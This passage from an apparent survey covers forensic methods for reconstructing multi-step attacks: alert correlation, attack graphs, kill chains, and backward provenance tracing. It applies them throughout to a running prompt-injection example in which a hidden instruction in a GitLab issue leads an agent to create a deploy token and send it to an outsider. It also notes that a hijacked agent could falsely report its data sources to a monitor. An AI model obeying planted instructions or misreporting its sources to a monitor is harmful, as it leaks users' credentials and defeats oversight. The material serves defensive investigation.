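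Two checks remove bad guesses. The first compares details that must match across the gap. In this example, the scanned computer must be the one that sent or received the remote command. The second compares guesses with the raw record of network traffic. If there was no file transfer traffic between the two alerts, the missing step can't have been an attack on the file server. Finally, Ning and colleagues merge guesses that could refer to the same event, which reduced about 300 guesses to 16 in one experiment.

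The test of the repair used recorded traffic from a staged attack, with every alert about the takeover of Sadmind deleted. The deletion split the attack's chains into pieces. In traffic from inside the network, the method restored three Sadmind takeovers, all correctly, but it also added attacks of two other types, none of which had happened. In traffic from the network's outer zone, it again restored three takeovers correctly and added one false attack. The test removed only one type of alert, and a person did part of the check against the raw traffic. It still shows that a repaired chain can contain steps that never happened, so readers need to see which steps a detector reported and which ones the method guessed.

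For the GitLab theft, the map would suggest that the agent created a token between steps 2 and 7, or perhaps that it read an existing one from a file. The first check, which requires both alerts to come from the same run, wouldn't remove the style guide from the chain, because the agent read it in that run. The outside address would distinguish the two texts, but creating a token doesn't involve an address, so the chain can't carry the address through step 5. Someone would have to add "the agent knows this address" as a separate prerequisite of step 7.

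Checking against the raw record is much more useful here than it was for network traffic. File transfer traffic only shows that an attack on the file server was possible. A full agent log contains the call that created the token, with its arguments and fingerprint, even though no detector flagged it. The repair fails if that call is missing from the log, or if the agent obtained the token in a way that isn't on the map.

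### Testing whether one series of alerts predicts another

The map and the lists of prerequisites contain only what someone has thought of. In *Discovering Novel Attack Strategies from INFOSEC Alerts*, Qin and Lee (2004) look for links that nobody has described. Their statistical method, which they had introduced the year before, uses the Granger causality test from economics.

For the test, Qin and Lee divide time into 60-second slots and count the alerts of each type in every slot, so five days give 7,200 counts per type. To find out whether alerts of type X help to predict alerts of type Y, they fit two models. One predicts each count of Y from the last p counts of Y, and the other also uses the last p counts of X. Here p is the time lag, measured in slots.

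If X is useful, the second model makes smaller errors. Let R₀ be the sum of squared errors of the model without X, R₁ the sum for the model with X, and N the number of slots. The test compares the improvement with the error that remains:

index = ((R₀ − R₁) ÷ p) ÷ (R₁ ÷ (N − 3p − 1))

If X adds nothing, the index follows a known distribution, which gives the probability of getting by chance a value at least as large as the one observed. With thousands of slots, a link can pass this test easily while explaining only 1% of the variation. Suppose p is 3 and adding X lowers the squared error from 1,000 to 990. The index is then about 24, far above the 2.6 or so that it would exceed by chance one time in twenty.

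Qin and Lee tried this on a simulated network attacked by worms. They first joined alerts with a method that estimates the probability of a link from known prerequisites and consequences. This left several separate chains. The Granger test then found further links that connected them, though some of the links were false. Qin and Lee gave the statistical links less weight, with a formula that limited their confidence to 0.72 even when the test result was certain.

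The word "causality" in the test's name is misleading. Qin and Lee say in a footnote that it should be understood as correlation, and they acknowledge that two unrelated types of alert can pass the test if they happen to share a strong pattern.

*On the use of different statistical tests for alert correlation* (Maggi and Zanero, 2007) examined how much the result depends on the time lag, whose value Qin and Lee had not documented. The study used recorded traffic and computer activity from 1999. A detector on the network raised 128 alerts about one computer, and a detector on that computer raised 1,070. An attack has to cross the network before it reaches the computer, so the network alerts should help predict the computer's alerts, but not the reverse.

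The test gave the expected result with 60-second slots and a lag of two or three, but only at a lenient threshold that accepts a one-in-five chance of a false positive. Other lags gave inconclusive or opposite results, and some settings suggested that each series caused the other. A standard procedure for choosing the best lag didn't resolve this, because the lag it selected varied widely between parts of the data.

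Maggi and Zanero admit that this isn't conclusive. Their data were old and had known flaws, the attacks were too simple, and many of them were visible to only one of the two detectors. The alerts may not have contained causal relationships for the test to find. Their detectors also looked for unusual behaviour, while the earlier work used detectors that recognise known attacks. Even so, an investigator can't rely on the direction of a link if it changes with a setting that nobody knows how to choose.

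One proposed method measures the delay between each network alert and the next alert on the computer. In the 1999 data, delays after related network alerts fitted a smooth curve well, and delays after alerts about other computers did not. The evidence is thin because each sample had only about 40 delays, the curves were tested on the same delays they were fitted to, and the contrast in a second data set was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

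The Granger test is little use for a single GitLab theft, because one run contains only one hidden instruction and one stolen token, with no series to predict. A company with thousands of runs could count alerts across all of them, but it might then find the wrong pattern. For example, if colleagues post reminders every week before the build server's token expires, and agents replace the token soon afterwards, the reminders will predict new tokens well, while a rare hidden instruction will predict them badly even if it caused the only theft.

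### Alerts from agent monitors

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 join alerts from separate agent monitors. Most related work joins other kinds of data. For example, AgentSight, a recorder by Zheng and colleagues, joins model responses with system events.

*ChainWatch* (2026) comes closer. It looks at agents that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and applies the idea that a sequence of events can reveal an attack that no single event shows. Its review of three existing defences for MCP found that their published tests covered single calls or single servers and included no multi-step attacks.

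*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) joins messages instead of alerts. It puts every incoming message from all of an agent's sessions into one chronological log and uses a language model to find attacks that run across sessions. This avoids missed alerts, because the model also reads messages that no detector flagged. For comparison, the same model also judges each session separately. If that catches every attack, reading the combined log is unnecessary. The same comparison would be useful for the GitLab theft, since a monitor that reads the whole run might not need any alerts.

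Joining alerts requires detectors that can tell an attack from normal work. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a standard rule engine that watches system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. With its default rules, the engine flagged every attack and also every harmless session. The rules were meant for servers, and the normal behaviour of Claude's command-line program triggered them. Similarity would group such alerts, and prerequisites could link them into plausible chains, but harmless sessions would produce chains too.

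Using a language model to join the alerts doesn't remove this dependence. According to *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating network intrusions, current methods that build graphs of alerts still include many false alerts and miss many real ones. Its example is OCR-APT, which uses a language model to correlate alerts and write a report. In one case, OCR-APT focused on minor events such as port scans and overlooked the critical stages of the attack.

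## Matching a run against attack graphs and kill chains

Linking alerts by similarity, prerequisites or timing starts from the alerts themselves. An investigator can also start from a description of possible attacks, prepared before any alert fires, and check how well a run fits it. One such description is an attack graph, which maps the steps open to an attacker on one system and shows how each step's results enable later steps. Another is a kill chain, which models attacks in general as a fixed sequence of stages, from preparation to the final harm.

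### How an attack graph is built

*Correlating Intrusion Events and Building Attack Scenarios Through Attack Graph Distances* (Noel, Robertson and Jajodia, 2004) builds its attack graph from a model of the network and a list of exploits. The model covers the machines, the connections between them, and the known weaknesses in their programs. A vulnerability scanner, which checks machines for known flaws, can produce this model automatically. An exploit is a way of using a weakness. It has preconditions, such as user access on one machine and a connection to a vulnerable service on another, and postconditions, such as full control of the attacked machine.

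Software then draws an arrow from one exploit to another whenever the earlier one supplies something the later one needs. For example, if a flaw in a web server gives an attacker control of that machine, and the machine can reach a vulnerable database server, an arrow leads from the web exploit to the database exploit. Noel and colleagues don't fix a starting point or a goal, because the attacker may be an employee who is already inside.

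The preconditions resemble the prerequisites that Cui wrote for alerts, but an exploit appears on the graph only if this network has the weakness it needs. That reduces the guesswork when a detector misses a step. Ning and colleagues had to consider an attack on the file server because such attacks exist, but an attack graph would leave it out if the file server had no known flaw. Building the graph takes a lot of manual work. The team looked into almost 2,000 weaknesses and described about 650 exploits. The graph also can't include flaws that nobody has reported.

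### Scoring a link by graph distance

The distance between two exploits is the number of arrows on the shortest path from one to the other, or infinity if there is no path. Software computes all the distances in advance. When an alert arrives, the software finds the matching exploit and adds the alert to a chain if the distance from the chain's last alert is finite. A distance of 1 means the new step could directly follow the last one. If the alerts belong together, a distance of 3 means the detectors missed at least two steps in between.

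Single distances are unreliable because detectors make mistakes, so the method smooths them:

score = α × previous score + (1 − α) × (1 ÷ distance)

The first alert in a chain scores 1. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the earlier links count, and Noel and colleagues find that 0.3 to 0.4 generally works well. Consecutive alerts that score above a threshold form one attack. In one experiment, they placed eight alerts on a graph made from scans of real machines. With α at 0.4, the calculation is:

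| Alert | Distance from the previous alert | 1 ÷ distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives two attacks, one covering alerts 1 to 4 and the other covering alerts 6 to 8. With very little smoothing, alerts 3 and 7 also fall below the threshold, and the two attacks split into four. With α at 0.9, all the alerts merge into one attack.

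Noel and colleagues interpret alert 5 as the probable start of the second attack, but its score is below the threshold, so the method leaves it out of both attacks. An investigator looking for the origin of the second attack would miss the most useful alert.

Another experiment used a constructed series of 48 alerts. Distances of 1 and 2 represented a real attack with some missed steps, and distances of 2 and 3 represented unrelated events. Smoothing separated the two, but the labels were based on the assumption that attacks have short distances.

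The largest test covered nine machines and 105 exploits. The team injected 10,000 alerts, some isolated and some from multi-step attacks, and the method separated the two kinds correctly at a threshold of 0.55. It took about 24 milliseconds per alert. The paper doesn't give the number of attacks. The same people drew the attack graph and staged the attacks, so the test doesn't cover an intruder who uses a weakness missing from the graph. The graph also contained a path for 10,395 of the 11,025 possible pairs of exploits, so checking whether one step could lead to another ruled out only 6% of pairs. The method therefore relied mostly on the length of the path to separate the alerts.

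### The stages of a kill chain

An attack graph has to be redrawn for every network, whereas a kill chain is meant to fit any intrusion. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term from military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven stages. The GitLab theft fits some of them:

| Stage | In a network intrusion | In the GitLab theft |
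|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker researches and chooses a target | The stranger learns that an agent reads this project's issues |
| Weaponization | The attacker packs a remote-control program into something like a PDF file | The stranger writes the hidden instruction |
| Delivery | The file arrives by email, website or USB stick | The stranger files the issue |
| Exploitation | The attacker's code starts, through a flaw or a user's mistake | The agent follows the instruction |
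| Installation | The program settles in so that the attacker keeps access | Nothing, unless the token counts as lasting access |
| Command and control | The computer contacts the attacker's server for orders | Nothing |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker steals or damages data | The token goes to the stranger's address |

Hutchins and colleagues conclude from the model that blocking any one stage stops the attack, and that an analyst who detects a late stage can assume the earlier ones succeeded and should reconstruct them. The second rule is a good reason to look beyond step 7 for how the instruction arrived. Taken literally, it would also make the investigator look for an installed program and a control channel that never existed.

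MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It separates tactics, an attacker's short-term goals, from techniques, the means of reaching them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). For example, keeping access to a computer is a tactic, and changing the programs that run at startup is one technique for it. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

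The kill chain lists events in one order, while ATT&CK lists many ways to reach each goal, and the same technique can serve several goals. *Taking Security Strategy to the Next Level*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, notes that real attackers may skip or combine the kill chain's stages, and that the kill chain leaves out what attackers do on the computer itself.

A match with an ATT&CK technique is not evidence of an attack. For example, intruders run ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, to learn about a network, but ordinary users run it to diagnose a broken connection. Strom and colleagues, who give this example, suggest recording such commands without necessarily raising an alert each time. The same policy would suit the creation of deploy tokens.

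### Ranking chains of events by their stages

Several techniques in connected stages might be stronger evidence than a single technique. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) tests this on operating system records. It first turns the records into a provenance graph, which shows how data passed between programs, files and network connections. Rules based on ATT&CK then pick out suspicious steps and assign each to one of seven stages: initial compromise, foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, movement to other machines, completion of the mission, and cleanup.

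Most of HOLMES's rules for later stages apply only if data could have flowed from an earlier stage. To discard weak connections, HOLMES counts how many separate programs an attacker would have to take over to control the whole flow. If a hacked web server writes to its log and an administrator opens that log with an unrelated program, the count is two. The experiments allowed connections with a count of up to three.

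HOLMES then scores each connected group of steps. Each stage gets a value of 2, 6, 8 or 10 based on its most severe step, or 1 if no step matches. HOLMES raises each value to a power, from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, and multiplies the results, so every extra stage raises the score sharply. In one attack, a user's browser downloaded and ran a malicious program, which stole a file. The attack's stages had values of 10, 6, 1, 8, 1, 8 and 6, for a score of 1,163,881.

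The main test used nine attacks that professional testers carried out on seven computers for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The logs covered 20 days, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The lowest attack score was 608, for an attack the testers didn't finish, and the highest score for harmless activity was 338. The researchers used this gap to set a threshold for a live test, where they didn't know the attacks in advance.

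That test lasted two weeks, with a threshold of 1,378. Milajerdi and colleagues observed no missed attacks, but some system administrators who logged in remotely set off false alarms. Under HOLMES's published rules, for example, an administrator who connects from an unfamiliar address (2), opens a command line (6), switches to full rights (8) and checks which account is active (8) scores about 5,050 before the system filters out behaviour it has learned is normal. An attack like the unfinished one would score 608, below the threshold. Two further weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms.

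*Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) also considers the order of the stages. Its system, RapSheet, works with a commercial security tool that already raises alerts for ATT&CK techniques. RapSheet starts from the earliest alert on a chain of events and collects every later alert that descends from it. It then finds the longest series of these alerts that follows ATT&CK's order of tactics and multiplies their individual scores. It leaves out alerts that don't fit the order, so an attacker can't lower the score by adding irrelevant steps.

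The test ran for a week on 34 computers that a product development team at the security company Symantec used for normal work. Testers simulated attacks on three of the machines. The tool raised 58,096 alerts, 1.9% of which came from the simulated attacks. RapSheet grouped the alerts into 681 chains, 5 of them real. A threshold low enough to keep all 5 removed 97.8% of the 676 false chains, leaving about 15 false chains and the 5 real ones for a person to read.

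Using the order of alerts clearly helped. A randomly chosen real chain outranked a randomly chosen false one about 99% of the time, compared with 79% when RapSheet multiplied all the alert scores and ignored their order. However, the test had only five real chains, and three came from variations of the same attack. Hassan and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing the scores. They acknowledge that a missed alert can break a chain once RapSheet has thinned out its older logs, and that an attacker might lower the score somewhat by changing the order of steps. Reordering is hard on a network because some steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an intruder usually has to gain higher rights before opening protected files. The GitLab agent has an owner's rights from the beginning, so it doesn't face that constraint.

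### Versions for agents

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use the word promptware for prompts that make a language model application behave like malware. Their kill chain also has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context window.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid, which is usually called jailbreaking.
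3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives beyond one session.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised application.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

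Reconnaissance comes much later here than in the 2011 model. The attacker doesn't need to know the target in advance, because the planted text can have the language model gather that information after the text arrives. Command and control requires persistence, but Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip most other stages, merge them, or run them at the same time. They describe their kill chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification.

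How a planted instruction persists affects how an investigator can trace it. An instruction in a stored email or document has an effect only when the application retrieves that item, so the investigator should check what each session retrieved. An instruction in the application's long-term memory can affect every later session, including those that retrieve nothing related to it. Some planted instructions take effect only after a later event, such as a particular reply from the user, so harmless steps come between the input and the harm.

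Brodt and colleagues apply the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 have four or five stages, and none has more. Only one includes reconnaissance, and only two include command and control. The attacks from 2023 have two or three stages, while several later ones have five. An early five-stage example is a 2024 research worm that spread between email assistants by copying itself into outgoing messages.

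The increase may partly reflect what researchers chose to demonstrate, since many of the cases are demonstrations rather than criminal attacks. The collection also contains no ordinary runs, so it shows that the stages can describe attacks but not how often harmless work would match them.

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. It keeps ATT&CK's division into tactics and techniques and adds goals specific to AI, such as gaining access to a model (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). MITRE (2026) reports that a project to expand ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques in the first release aimed at agents. One of them, AI Agent Context Poisoning, covers manipulating an agent's context to influence its answers or actions.

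The hidden instruction in the GitLab issue fits that description. A standard name helps investigators compare incidents, but they have to establish that the text influenced the agent before using it. MITRE also offers a knowledge graph for searching ATLAS, which connects entries in the catalogue but doesn't replace a map of what a particular agent can do.

### The theft and an ordinary task

Suppose an administrator asks the same agent to deal with an issue filed by the company that hosts the project's build server. The issue reports that the server's deploy token has expired. The agent reads the issue, goes to the settings, opens the tokens page, creates a token, builds a request that contains it and sends the request to the hosting company's address. The task is legitimate, yet every action has a counterpart in the theft:

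| Agent's action | Step on an attack graph | Promptware stage | Reason in the administrator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an outsider's issue | Outside text reaches the agent | Initial access | The hosting company reported a problem |
| Opens the settings and tokens pages | The agent reaches the token form | Reconnaissance, on a loose reading | Tokens are created there |
| Creates a token | The agent holds a credential | No clear stage | The old token has expired |
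| Builds and sends a request | An outsider holds the credential | Actions on objective | The build server is at an outside address |

Creating the token is hard to assign to a kill-chain stage. In a network intrusion it might count as persistence, because the token keeps working after the run ends, but Brodt and colleagues use that stage only for instructions that survive the run. It may not be privilege escalation either, since the agent is allowed to create tokens. Brodt and colleagues accept that an attacker may need only initial access when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway.

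Graph distance can't separate the two runs, because the administrator's task and the theft get the same scores whichever map the investigator uses. The scores do depend on the map. If alerts fire at steps 2, 5 and 7 and the map includes every page the agent must open, the distances between alerts are 3 and 2. With α at 0.4, the scores are then 1.00, 0.60 and 0.54, which puts the last alert just below the 0.55 threshold. If the map includes only the steps that give an attacker something new, both distances are 1 and all three scores are 1.00.

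The two runs differ in the user's request and the destination, but neither model takes these into account.

### What carries over to agents

Drawing part of an attack graph for an agent is straightforward because software can list the agent's tools, the accounts it uses, the pages it can open and the addresses it can reach. These correspond to the connections and privileges on a network.

Agents have no counterpart to the known weaknesses used to build an attack graph. A scanner can check whether a machine runs a vulnerable program, but it can't list everything a text might cause a model to do. Brodt and colleagues also point out that prompt injection, unlike older attacks that insert commands into a database query, has no fixed outcome, so the same text may work in one run and fail in the next.

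A cautious investigator would therefore have to draw an arrow from every text the agent reads to every action it is permitted to take. The 2004 test relied mainly on distance, but here every distance would be 1, so it would not help the investigator choose between the issue, the colleague's comment and the style guide.

Matching by stages has a different problem, because an agent can do serious harm in very few of them. Suppose the hidden instruction counts as a critical initial compromise (10) and the outgoing request as a severe step towards completing the mission (8). With no other stage, HOLMES's formula gives the theft a score of about 351, far below the 1,378 of the live test and the 5,050 of the administrator's remote session. Different weights could correct this, but they would also raise the score of every ordinary run in which an agent reads an outside page and then sends something.

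Repetition is also a problem, because one run can contain dozens of possible initial accesses as the agent reads, acts and reads again. RapSheet's longest ordered series could begin with either the issue or the style guide and still have its stages in the correct order.

Harm caused without an attacker has no stages of intrusion. The support agent imagined by Siu and colleagues changed the password rules for a whole organisation because its own reasoning went wrong. An investigator who assumes that a late stage implies earlier ones would search that run for hostile text. If the run is long, the investigator has a good chance of finding text that looks like a plausible cause, and blaming it would create a false link.

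Even an incomplete attack graph or kill chain can still narrow the investigator's search. For example, Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's rule that data theft requires exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that can't reach outside addresses can't have sent the token to a stranger itself, however persuasive the issue was. Ordinary software enforces that limit, so the investigator doesn't have to predict what the model would do.

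Permissions can also help rank the suspected texts. Suppose only members of the GitLab project can edit the style guide. If the log stores each author's text separately, the investigator can examine the issue text first and move the style guide and the colleague's comment to the bottom of the list. Both should stay on the list because a stranger might have stolen a member's account or had a change to the style guide accepted.

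## Following data backwards from the harmful action

In backward tracing, the investigator picks the harmful event and works back through the log, collecting everything that could have affected it. Attack graphs and kill chains start instead from what an attacker might do.

The method comes from investigations of hacked computers, and its basic algorithm dates from 2003. It needs a log of events in which one item can affect another. A program that reads a file depends on that file from then on. A file depends on any program that writes to it, and a program depends on the one that started it. The algorithm reads this log from the latest event to the earliest:

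1. Put the harmful item in a graph and give it a cutoff, which is the time by which the investigator knows something was wrong.
2. Go to the next event back. If it affected an item in the graph before that item's cutoff, draw an arrow from the source of the effect to the item.
3. If the source isn't in the graph yet, add it, with the time of this event as its cutoff.
4. Repeat until the log runs out.

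Suppose an administrator finds at 14:10 that a server's password file has changed. With invented events, the trace might go like this:

| Time | Event | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:09 | Web server starts a backup program | Skips it, because the backup program isn't in the graph |
| 14:08 | Installer reads a notes file | Skips it, because the installer isn't in the graph yet |
| 14:07 | Installer writes the password file | Adds the installer |
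| 14:06 | Installer reads a script | Adds the script |
| 14:05 | Web server starts the installer | Adds the web server |
| 14:04 | Web server reads its settings | Adds the settings file |
| 14:03 | Command shell writes the notes file | Skips it, because the notes file isn't in the graph |
| 14:02 | Command shell writes the script | Adds the command shell |
| 14:01 | Web server starts the command shell | Draws an arrow between them |

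The trace leads to a command shell that a web server has no obvious reason to start, so the shell is a good place to look for a break-in. The trace excludes the notes file because the installer read it only after changing the passwords. The settings file probably had no effect, but the trace includes it because the algorithm checks only whether an item could have had an effect, so the graph shows possible flow rather than dependence.

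An event counts if it began before the cutoff, even if it was still in progress then. Cui's rule for joining alerts would exclude unfinished events.

### When nearly everything is connected

On a busy computer, the same algorithm can link an item to almost everything that happened before it. A browser may run for days and read thousands of inputs, and the algorithm treats each thing the browser writes as depending on every input it had read by then. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

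*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who keeps a browser and an email program open. The user visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email links to a malicious page, and the user downloads and runs a program that opens a back door.

Tracing back from that program leads to the browser and then to 225 network connections, any of which could have delivered the file. The connection closest in time is the wrong one, because it went to Google. A separate part of the browser saves files after a delay, and 21 harmless connections were active between the time the page was visited and the time the file was saved. Choosing by recency in the GitLab theft would also give the wrong answer, the style guide.

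### Making the graph smaller

Lee and colleagues' BEEP system splits a long-running program into short units. Such programs usually spend their time in a loop that waits for an event and then handles it. Each pass through the loop is a unit, and it often deals with a single email, page or request. All 94 long-running Linux programs the team examined had this structure.

BEEP finds the loops during trial runs and modifies the program to log where each unit begins. Units can also pass data to each other through memory, as when one loads a page and another saves a file from it, so BEEP logs their use of that memory too. The backward trace then follows only the inputs of the units linked to the harmful action.

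In the phishing example, this reduced the graph from 354 arrows to 23 and led to the right email. An older method, which started a new piece whenever a program read from the network, left 145 arrows and lost the path to the email.

Lee and colleagues also traced back from 100 randomly chosen files on a laptop that someone had used for a day. BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller than those from the standard Linux log. This test measured only size, but in three staged attacks whose causes the team knew, BEEP's graphs were about 41 times smaller and still included the cause. In one attack, an employee copied text from one of three secret files into a web page and downloaded the text at home. The standard trace included all three files and 38 connections as possible parts of the leak, while BEEP's included one secret file and one connection.

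Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, object that a company often can't modify the commercial software it runs. Their system, NoDoze, which shares some developers with the later RapSheet, leaves programs as they are and ranks paths by rarity. A database records how often each kind of event has happened in the organisation, and rare events get high anomaly scores. NoDoze then spreads the scores along the graph's arrows, so an ordinary event between rare ones also becomes suspicious. It keeps the part of the graph with the highest score.

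In the main example, an employee downloads malware that connects to other machines in the company. When the computer slows down, a technician runs a diagnostic tool that also connects to another machine. The two connections raise similar alerts. The technician's commands are common in the company, but the malware makes the print service start a program that reads and writes many files, which had never happened there before.

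The test used 364 alerts from five days at a research company, 50 of them from attack cases and simulated malware. Hassan and colleagues estimate that a cutoff on the scores would remove 84% of the false alarms. For real alerts, the graphs were about 100 times smaller than those from ordinary tracing.

An attacker who knows that investigators look for rare events can avoid causing them. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, 2020) describes an exercise in which attackers logged in with stolen credentials and ran ransomware named after a popular clean-up tool, which also reads and deletes many files. The attack had only one of the usual stages, so HOLMES, which scores attacks by their stages, would also have had trouble with it.

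Their own system, MORSE, attaches labels to data and weakens them as they spread. Each item has an integrity value from 0 to 1, and a value below 0.5 marks it as suspicious. A program that reads a file takes the lower of its own value and the file's. If the program seems benign, MORSE weakens the label in two ways:

- Decay raises the program's value towards 0.75 as time passes. Hossain and colleagues reason that hostile input usually takes over a program soon after the program reads it, or not at all.
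- Attenuation applies when the program writes to an existing file. The file's value can't be higher than the program's value plus a small bonus. To pass an attack along a chain of files, an attacker would need every file to contain a working attack on the next program.

At each update, decay replaces the program's value with

new value = d × old value + (1 − d) × 0.75

where d is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose d is 0.5 and a browser's value falls to 0 when it reads a hostile page. The value rises to 0.375 at the first update and about 0.56 at the second, after which the files it writes no longer count as suspicious. Programs that look malicious get neither kind of weakening. A benign program that a malicious one started recovers only to 0.45, which is still suspicious.

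Decay and attenuation cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten on data from two government-sponsored exercises. They also made the graphs 35 times smaller without losing any significant attacker activity.

These remedies rely on how ordinary programs behave, and agents behave differently. An agent also works in a loop, but each pass rereads text that earlier passes left in the context window, so splitting the run into steps rules out few earlier inputs. Decay is even riskier, because an agent can act on a planted instruction many steps after reading it. Rarity seems more promising for the GitLab theft, where the stranger's address would be new to the company, but any new supplier's address would be new too.

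### A language model that traces backwards

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking*, use a language model to choose which paths to follow. Their prototype, TrackAgent, investigates ordinary computers, not agents. Starting from an alert, it gives the model one event at a time. If the model judges the event relevant to the attack, TrackAgent adds it to the graph and queues the events that led to it. Otherwise it abandons that path. TrackAgent ends the trace when the graph has almost stopped growing.

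With each event, the model gets an explanation of the log's fields, plus related passages from ATT&CK and from reports on past attacks. It also gets a short narrative of the trace so far, with more detail on recent events, and a list of the ATT&CK tactics already found. The list helps the model detect when the trace has reached the attacker's point of entry.

Ten test attacks compared TrackAgent with NoDoze and with DepImpact, which scores arrows by features such as their timing and the amount of data:

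| System | Attack events found | Share of retained events that belonged to the attack | Arrows in the final graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 50–88% | 5–24% | 50–252 |
| DepImpact | 50–82% | 13–45% | 32–130 |
| TrackAgent | 63–94% | 42–66% | 12–73 |

TrackAgent did best on all three measures in every attack, starting from logs of up to 3.8 million events. But 34% to 58% of the events it kept were unrelated to the attack.

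TrackAgent's worst result came when it mistook a later step for the start of the attack, because the model chose the wrong tactic for a technique that can serve several. Even so, results were worse without the list of tactics. On four of the attacks, leaving it out increased the average graph from 37 arrows to 125 and reduced the share of arrows that belonged to the attack from 53% to 17%.

Leaving out the reports on past attacks made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect the model had already learned about these attacks in training, so an unfamiliar attack could be harder to trace. An attacker chooses some of the text the model reads, such as file names and commands, and the tests didn't measure whether that text could mislead the model.

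### A graph of an agent's tool calls

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the arguments of an agent's tool calls. Its nodes are the user's request and every tool call. For each argument, an arrow runs from the source of the value to the call that uses it. For example, if the user names an issue and the agent opens it, an arrow runs from the request to the call that opens the issue.

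The graph also shows how many consecutive untrusted retrievals led to an argument. An untrusted retrieval is a call that reads content an outsider may have written. If an argument comes from an untrusted retrieval, its count is 1 plus the highest count among that retrieval's own arguments. If it comes from anything else, its count is 0. If it has several sources, its count is the highest that any of them gives.

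For the GitLab theft, treating step 6 as a tool call of its own, the graph looks like this:

| Call | Argument | Source of the value | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the issue (step 1) | Issue number | User's request | 0 |
| Open the style guide | Project | User's request | 0 |
| Open the settings and tokens pages (steps 3 and 4) | Project | User's request | 0 |
| Create the token (step 5) | Name and access | Issue page | 1 |
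| Build the request (step 6) | Address | Issue page | 1 |
| Build the request (step 6) | Token | Step 5 | 0 |
| Send the request (step 7) | Complete request | Step 6 | 0 |

No arrow leaves the style guide because no later call uses a value from it. Following the data backwards therefore correctly excludes the style guide, which matching prerequisites couldn't do. The colleague's comment is harder to exclude because it is on the same page as the hidden instruction, so both belong to the same node.

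The count is 0 at step 7, where the harm occurs, because building a request isn't a retrieval and so resets the count. The arrows still lead from step 7 through step 6 to the issue, so an investigator should follow them rather than rely on the count.

Sequeira and colleagues treat a count of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker has passed text through several sources to disguise its origin. The theft would have a count of 2 if the issue linked to an outside page and the token's name came from that page. A harmless task that follows a link can get the same count. For example, the administrator's request to send a new token to the hosting company can reach 2 if the company's issue links to a page of instructions.

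The agent reports the sources shown in this graph. Added instructions require it to state where each value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. A hijacked agent could falsely report that the token's name came from the user, so Agent-Sentry checks whether a supposedly copied value appears in its reported source, and separately searches earlier untrusted text for the value. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce but do not eliminate the system's reliance on the agent's reports.

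Agent-Sentry uses the graph to block actions. A classifier trained on earlier runs settles most cases, a list of familiar values settles a few more, and a language model compares the rest with the user's request. On 5,380 runs that its developers generated, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. It blocked a larger share of harmless runs on GitHub, 8.2%, where agents often have good reason to use text from an issue.

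The system was also less reliable on tasks that other people had written. After training on the generated runs, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs from AgentDojo and a related suite, AgentDyn. The paper's abstract gives much better figures for these suites, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Those figures are for a different version, which uses fixed rules, and the team fitted and tested it on the same runs. When the team used separate runs for fitting and testing, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

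The language model did almost as well without the graph-based checks. With a carefully tuned prompt, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs on the generated set. With an untuned prompt, those figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. On this evidence, the graph's main benefits are speed (0.07 seconds of checking per run instead of 2.4) and less reliance on a well-tuned prompt.

### Checking whether an action has support

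An agent can also misuse a tool when nobody has attacked it. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), She, Liang and Kang give the example of an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him. They call such an action misaligned, meaning it departs from what the user wanted. They do not address malicious behaviour.

Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks three things before each tool call runs:

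1. The tool must help with some part of the user's request.
2. The arguments must come from the request, the tool's documentation or earlier results, and they must suit the request.
3. The request must not have another plausible meaning that would call for a different action.

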